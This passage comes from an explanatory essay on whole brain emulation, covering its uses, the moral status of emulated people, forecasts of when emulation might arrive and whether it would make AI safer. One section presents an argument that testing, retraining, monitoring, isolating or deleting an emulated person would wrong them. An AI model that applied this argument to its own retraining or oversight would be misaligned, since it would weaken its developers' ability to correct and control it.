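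Even so, this is the most convincing of the five uses. A good model of a mouse, or even of a single circuit, would be useful long before anyone could emulate a person, and general-purpose AI doesn't replace it. Its main competitors are digital twins, which are cheaper but may fail when a drug or disease changes how the brain works. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* mentions the hope that virtual animals could replace real ones in experiments. This would be an ethical improvement only if the virtual animals didn't suffer.

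### What a copied brain would still lack

An emulation would start with the abilities of the person it copies. Running it faster, or running many copies at once, would produce more work, but copies of a good chemist might all miss the same idea. A trained AI isn't limited in this way, because its developers can change its size, training data and goals.

A working emulation would not explain how thinking works, as Sandberg and Bostrom accepted. Experiments on it would be much easier than on a living brain, but someone would still have to design and interpret them.

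An emulation would not supply a robot body either. The emulated brain would send signals meant for human muscles and expect sensations from human skin and joints. Engineers would need to build hands, motors and sensors, and translate between them and the brain. In Eon's virtual fly, separately trained controllers handled most of this translation. The emulation would have to stay in a data centre, because 20,000 chips won't fit in a robot. Its connection to the robot would probably be fast enough, since Hanson calculates that ems running a thousand times faster than people could meet without noticeable delay from up to 15 kilometres apart, which is equivalent to 15,000 kilometres at human speed.

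A copy might behave badly even if the original person behaved well. Someone who is honest at work and kind at home has never learned that they are one of 10,000 copies, that their body is dead, or that a company can switch them off. They might also behave quite differently with many loyal copies of themselves than they did among equals.

### Why an emulation might have moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of a dog whose owner dislikes dogs and lets someone kick it. The kick is wrong because it harms the dog, even though it doesn't wrong the owner.

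An emulation has a stronger claim to moral status than a chatbot. A language model may describe pain as humans do because it learned from human descriptions, whereas an emulation would describe pain because it runs a copy of the brain processes that produced such descriptions in the donor. If copying what the brain computes is enough for consciousness, an accurate emulation would also feel the pain, but there is no agreed test for whether it does.

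In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for how people should treat virtual animals. According to BioEdge, the principle is to assume that an emulation could have any mental property the original had, and to treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the protections of a laboratory mouse. If the principle were extended to people, an emulated person would get much the same protections as a living one. Researchers will lose some useful experiments if they wrongly assume that emulations have these mental properties, but if they wrongly assume the opposite, they could mistreat a great many conscious beings, because emulations are easy to copy.

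The risk would begin before the first successful emulation, because engineers would have to run faulty early versions to find the errors. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging thousands of brain scans. At first Emma's thoughts are barely coherent. She then spends a long period in something like a dream or psychosis, during which she may already be able to suffer.

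### Copying, pausing and editing a person

Once Emma can think clearly, the company tests her and adjusts her to make her safe. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this process could wrong her. Seven correspond to things AI developers routinely do with software.

| Practice with software | The corresponding wrong to a person |
|---|---|
| deleting a failed version | destruction |
| testing it in a fake environment | deception |
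| retraining it to remove unwanted goals | brainwashing |
| recording everything it does | surveillance |
| keeping it on an isolated computer | confinement |
| limiting its abilities | stunting |
| making it work without pay | exploitation |

The other three are creating her mainly for use, making her suffer and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

One defence is that the company could make Emma's life good overall, for example by giving her a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that other benefits don't erase a wrong. Someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that they once supported the colleague's pay rise. A pleasant life for one copy also does nothing for another that the company has already deleted. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay such systems until they have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that ethical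 alignment is impossible.

The story of Emma assumes very cheap emulation. One stage of her testing lasts about ten million subjective years, which would cost $3.5 quadrillion at $40,000 per subjective hour, and $3.5 trillion even after a thousandfold reduction. Real tests would have to be much shorter, which would harm the emulation less but also provide much less evidence that it was safe.

Deletion is the most disputed practice. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur, a short-lived copy, as a part of their life they choose not to remember rather than as death. Bradley and Saad hold that deleting a copy outright destroys a person and usually wrongs them seriously. The copy's age probably matters, because after an hour it differs from the original by an hour of memories, but after ten years it has friendships and plans of its own. Consent given before copying doesn't fully settle the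 matter, because the copy is the one who would be deleted, and it might change its mind.

Pausing copies instead of deleting them would avoid some of this conflict. Storing a paused emulation would take 3 to 5 petabytes, or roughly $50,000 of ordinary hard disks at the prices used earlier for mouse brain images. That is about the cost of running it for an hour, so a company could rarely justify deleting a copy to save money. But if the copy had a right to keep living at normal speed, its owner would owe it about $350 million of computing a year. Nobody could then afford to make copies casually, which would rule out Hanson's economy of disposable workers.

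Editing an emulation would need its consent, as surgery does. But an edit can change what the emulation would agree to. A company could make an emulation happy to work without pay, so the emulation's later approval would be weak evidence that the edit was acceptable.

### Is an emulated person safer than a trained AI?

Supporters of emulation can point out that we have thousands of years of experience with human motives. People usually care about their families, get tired, feel guilt and fear punishment. We design laws and institutions around such motives. Nobody has comparable experience with trained AI, whose goals come from a process that its developers only partly understand.

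But that experience also includes tyrants, fraudsters and decent people corrupted by power. Developers can rerun a trained AI millions of times, examine its internal activity and retrain it when it behaves badly. If an emulation is a person, doing the same to it may be seriously wrong. Its builders would then have to give up much of the testing that might make it safe, or violate the ethical standards that were part of the reason for wanting a human mind in charge.

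Computer security would also matter a great deal. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their computing time, but might destabilise world politics if computing power was easy to steal. They tentatively favoured sharing research openly, which they thought would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that ran it, and possibly more dangerous if they couldn't.

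That recommendation looks weaker now. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.2 model scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, and warns that such abilities could enable wide-reaching cyberattacks. They also help defenders repair their systems, so it is unclear who will benefit more. A thief who stole a hypothetical emulation today would need about 20,000 chips to run it, but if the cost fell a thousandfold, 20 would be enough. Progress that made emulations affordable to employers would therefore also make them much more attractive to steal, and a stolen copy might suffer as well as cause harm.

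Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested more tentatively that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger initial population would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

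Research on emulation could also affect the safety of ordinary AI. A partial model of the brain might reveal a better learning method years before anyone could emulate a whole person, and AI companies could use it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Sandberg discussed this risk and concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, because it depends more on scanning and copying brains than on understanding their algorithms. Their argument is more convincing for wiring maps than for research on how synapses change during learning. An emulation that can learn a job requires this research on synapses, which is also what AI developers would most want.

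## Whether emulation or machine learning arrives first

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and its dedicated funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with the hundreds of billions that AI companies spend. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, excluding medical research, while Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after a decade of work, whereas CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has 2,500 staff and over 12,000 outside collaborators.

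Machine-learning researchers also find out much sooner whether an idea works. They can train a small model overnight and change it the next day. A neuroscientist studying how synapses change may have to wait one to three months for cultured neurons to mature before starting an experiment. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes hundreds of failed attempts before researchers recorded brain activity in a larval zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain at synaptic resolution. Work on these combined zebrafish datasets began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million.

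AI companies can sell each improvement as soon as they make it and use the revenue to pay for the next one, whereas a half-finished human emulation has no obvious customers. Schons suggests that the first brain models to earn money might be of honeybees, which affect 5–8% of global crop production, or of mosquitoes. Investors do fund AI that takes ideas from the brain. The startup Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power, but it isn't trying to emulate a brain. It raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is probably more than ten years of dedicated emulation funding at the current rate.

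### When forecasters expect emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the most explicit forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg assumed that a human emulation needs three technologies and arrives with the last of them:

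arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

For hardware, the model samples a level of biological detail, from a distribution centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then calculates when that budget would buy enough computing power, using trends that eventually level off. For scanning, it samples a start date within the following 30 years and adds about a decade, give or take another decade. Neuroscience has the same start date but a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

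In 100,000 runs of Sandberg's model, the median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. The dates exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Hardware arrived last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical computing data, the median was 2059, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, and 51% of runs never succeeded. Sandberg acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

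If the estimate for five-compartment neurons is right, a project near the top of Sandberg's budget range could already afford the hardware, since renting 20,000 chips for a year costs about $410 million at the contract price in the section on computing power. That would make his median too late. But 12 of the 30 years have passed and nobody has begun scanning on the industrial scale that a human brain would require, which suggests the median is too early.

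Based on cost trends and discussions with more than 50 researchers, Schons estimated in October 2025 that the first step, a faithful emulation of a fly or larval fish, could take three to eight years and about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human brain is about a thousand times bigger than the mouse's, so if costs halved every two years, as they have for computing, closing that gap would take about 20 years. If costs fell as fast as they did for DNA sequencing, it could take less than ten.

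These are Schons's optimistic dates. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The $100 million budget also omits the cost of finding out how connections grow and disappear and how neuromodulators interact, because Schons considered both too uncertain to guess. For an emulation that can learn a job, the research on connections is probably more important than anything the budget includes.

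In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar estimates of three to eight years for a fly and a zebrafish, and probably a few decades for a human. This adds little evidence, because the institute was describing the 2025 report that Schons led and one of the institute's scientists co-authored. Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, is much more ambitious and aims to emulate a mouse within two years.

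The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were far more pessimistic. Their median estimates for emulating a brain were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, median | – | – | 2064 |
| Schons, optimistic | fly or fish, 2028–2033 | mid-2030s | late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | – | mid-2040s to mid-2050s | late 2060s to late 2090s |
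| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey median | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Eon Systems, company goal | – | about 2028 | – |

The survey's date for emulating a worm with 300 neurons is about ten years later than Schons's optimistic date for emulating a mouse with 70 million. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success, since many survey questions concerned memory. Most respondents also don't work on emulation, so they may know less about recent progress in scanning, but they may also be less prone to the optimism people have about their own projects.

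### How earlier forecasts have done

The boldest emulation forecasts have failed. Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years in 2009, and promised one by 2023 for the Human Brain Project. Neither effort produced a simulation, let alone an emulation. A more modest forecast is also running late. Schons expected the zebrafish wiring map to be ready in 2026, and in September Google's researchers still described it as upcoming. Sandberg's model gave almost no chance of a human emulation before 2030. That will almost certainly prove right, but nearly any sensible model would have predicted the same.

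Forecasters have sometimes been too pessimistic about a single stage. For example, the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for proofreading a mouse connectome looked far too high within two years, once PATHFINDER appeared. Hanson's expectation that emulations would arrive well before human-level AI now looks wrong.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group's forecast was still far closer to what happened than Markram's.

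### The latest forecasts for AGI

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved sharply in 2026, but in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier. Their preferred method measures how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend to the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

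Three months later the group concluded that events were moving much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That implies AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reached five months later.

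All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as AGI.

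A forecast that changes this much in three months could change again, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide. But the order of arrival doesn't depend on the exact date, and machine learning will almost certainly arrive first unless someone stops its development. If AGI came 20 years later than the group expects, it would arrive in the late 2040s, at about the same time as Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation would clearly come first only if AI progress stalled for decades while emulation met an optimistic schedule.

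### How AI could speed up emulation

AGI might greatly reduce the time needed to achieve brain emulation, because much of the work is already digital. It could trace and proofread neurons, design microscopes and experiments, write faster simulators and fit models to recordings. It could also coordinate thousands of specialised tasks that are now spread across separate laboratories.

Schons doubts that these gains would multiply, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many involving living or preserved tissue. Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, including four years spent growing cells, keeping animals, staining tissue and imaging it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take four years.

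Several of these steps have a minimum duration. Gels take hours to form and swell, and stains take time to soak in. The chemistry for a whole human brain would take at least several weeks, no matter how many people worked on it. More microscopes make imaging faster, but factories have to build them first. Cultured neurons won't mature in a day, however intelligent the researcher is. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would also test its methods on at least one mouse, and perhaps a monkey, before using them on a person.

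Better scanning methods would probably not avoid this. X-ray imaging can already show fixed tissue at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in pieces tens of micrometres across. Scanning a living brain in the same detail looks far harder, because light scatters in deep tissue and MRI signals from such tiny volumes are too weak. A superintelligent AI might find a method nobody has thought of, but it would still have to extract petabytes of information from a brain without damaging it.

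### Would emulation take a year after AGI?

The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of experiments on cultured neurons (see the section on learning) also estimates how soon a human emulation could follow AGI. It assumes that AI makes the digital work nearly free and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment.

| Step | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons behave and learn | 3–12 months | two to four batches of cultured neurons are enough |
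| Scan a mouse, emulate it and test it | 2–4 months | it works after one or two attempts |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | enough microscopes already exist |
| Total | 7–20 months | the steps happen one after another |

The memo describes the lower end as very optimistic and says the whole process could easily take more than a year. Some of the assumptions suggest it could take even longer.

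Scanning a human brain would take an estimated 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in four months would require 48,000 microscopes. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year. Someone would therefore have to expand production enormously while the mouse tests were still under way, and might build the wrong instrument. The estimate assumes that the tissue preparation used in LICONN will work with a light-sheet microscope 56 times as fast as LICONN's, a combination nobody has demonstrated at the necessary resolution. At LICONN's measured speed, a four-month scan would require about 2.7 million microscopes.

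Tissue handling is another weak point. The plan divides the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. If each cube needs an hour and a half of handling, the total is 1.8 million hours, or about 900 person-years, of work that robots could conceivably do. Joining the cubes is harder, because an axon ten centimetres long would cross about 100 cuts and the software would have to find the right continuation at each one.

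The schedule also allows no time for testing the human emulation. At five times human speed, an emulation would take 73 days to live one year. If engineers found after six subjective months that its memory was failing, they would have to change the learning rules and start again. A few weeks of good behavior in a mouse emulation can't show whether an emulated person's beliefs and skills will remain stable for years.

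The estimate could also be too slow in one respect, because AI might simulate the molecules in a synapse accurately enough to replace most experiments on cultured neurons. Such simulations currently take a lot of computation. Simulating one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine for ten seconds took about 2,400 processor-core hours, so simulating an hour would take about 860,000. But AI might find algorithms that are thousands of times more efficient, and a simulation shows every molecule at every moment, whereas a preserved neuron shows only one moment.

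A year is a reasonable minimum for the delay between the AI that makes emulation possible and the emulation itself. Several years seems more likely, because the microscopes, the joining of tissue and the human tests could each add a year or more. By then the AI would probably have improved a great deal.

### Bostrom's argument about two transitions

A human emulation that arrives after AGI could still matter if people trusted it more than the AGI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether people worried about AI should promote emulation research. He discussed three possible advantages, though he did not consider them decisive: emulations might be easier to understand than other AI, they might keep human motives, and they might lead to a more gradual increase in machine intelligence.

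One of his objections was that emulation would not be the last step. People, or the emulations themselves, would probably go on to build more powerful AI, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Let r_E be the risk of catastrophe from introducing emulations, r_A the risk from building advanced AI without them, and r_A′ the risk from building it later with their help. Getting emulations first is safer only if

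r_E + (1 − r_E) × r_A′ < r_A

For example, if AI carries a 20% risk and emulations carry 5%, developing emulations first lowers the total risk only if it reduces the later AI risk to below about 16%.

Bostrom's other main objection was that emulation research might produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, so it might gain human-like abilities without human motives. As an invented example, suppose the total risk is 10% if emulations come first, 20% if ordinary AI does and 25% if neuromorphic AI does. If a failed emulation project always led to neuromorphic AI, the project would reduce risk only if its chance of success was above one in three. A long project with many chances to fail can therefore increase risk even if its goal is good.

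Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, wasn't too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The expectation that they will arrive at about the same time no longer holds.

### Could partial knowledge of the brain speed up unsafe AI?

More recent critics of emulation research have developed the worry about neuromorphic AI. They point out that some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so AI companies will be able to use models of those parts long before anyone can emulate a person. These critics think emulation research is harmful until it succeeds completely, and that most projects will stop before then.

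Supporters could try to keep the research secret, but a project this large would need many laboratories and specialists. They could also copy the brain without trying to understand it, but engineers would still have to test models of small pieces, and methods that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. If they used machine learning to fill gaps in their measurements, the result would be both less human and more capable. A frozen emulation would avoid the dangerous learning rules, but it would also lose much of what makes an emulation useful.

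Scanning may be safer than research on learning. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that wiring maps look good for AI safety, partly because they could help researchers understand the circuits behind human social feelings. The critics partly accept this exception for scanning, but a useful emulation also requires research on learning, which the exception doesn't cover.

History gives some reason to think the effect on AI would be small, because most recent advances in machine learning owe little to neuroscience. The memo's author estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying these gives

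0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

so $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The critics reply that neuroscience has contributed little so far because it hasn't yet understood the brain's learning methods, and that emulation research would go straight for them. That is a fair objection to using an average. Flourish's $500 million shows that a company would be ready to use such a discovery.

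### Emulation during a pause in AI development

Emulation is most likely to arrive first if governments agree to stop building more powerful AI. During the pause, researchers could emulate trusted people, and the emulations might help with oversight or with deciding when to resume. The agreement would have to exempt the large computers that emulations run on, and inspectors would have to distinguish emulation projects from secret AI projects that use the same kind of chips.

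Money spent now helps only if it makes emulations arrive before a pause collapses when they otherwise would not have. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The probability that the time saved makes the difference is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when the expected length of the pause equals the time needed to build an emulation. If the pause is very stable, emulations arrive in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, they arrive too late either way. The memo's author expects $100 million to save only 0.3 months, because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier research. With T at 12 months, the highest possible probability is then

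0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure and multiplies it by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10% chance that a pause is politically possible, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. By this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

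The result depends heavily on how long emulation takes after AGI. If it took five years and early funding saved six months, the highest probability would be about 3.7%, four times the memo's figure. Early funding would also matter more if the pause began before AGI, because there would be no AGI to redo the work. But emulation would then follow something like Schons's schedule, and the pause would have to last for decades.

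Neither calculation makes emulation look like a good way to reduce the risk from AI in the next few years. The field is too small to use a billion dollars quickly, and AGI may arrive before it could train people and build laboratories. Money would be better spent on cheap tests of the uncertain steps. Schons estimates that finding out whether structure can predict how neurons behave would cost $50–100 million and take two to ten years. A faithful emulation of a fly or fish would cost about as much and would be valuable to neuroscience even if no one ever emulated a person. Schons began studying emulation mainly in the hope of making advanced AI safer. Given how fast AI is developing, Schons is now less sure that emulation would do so and puts more weight on its scientific uses.
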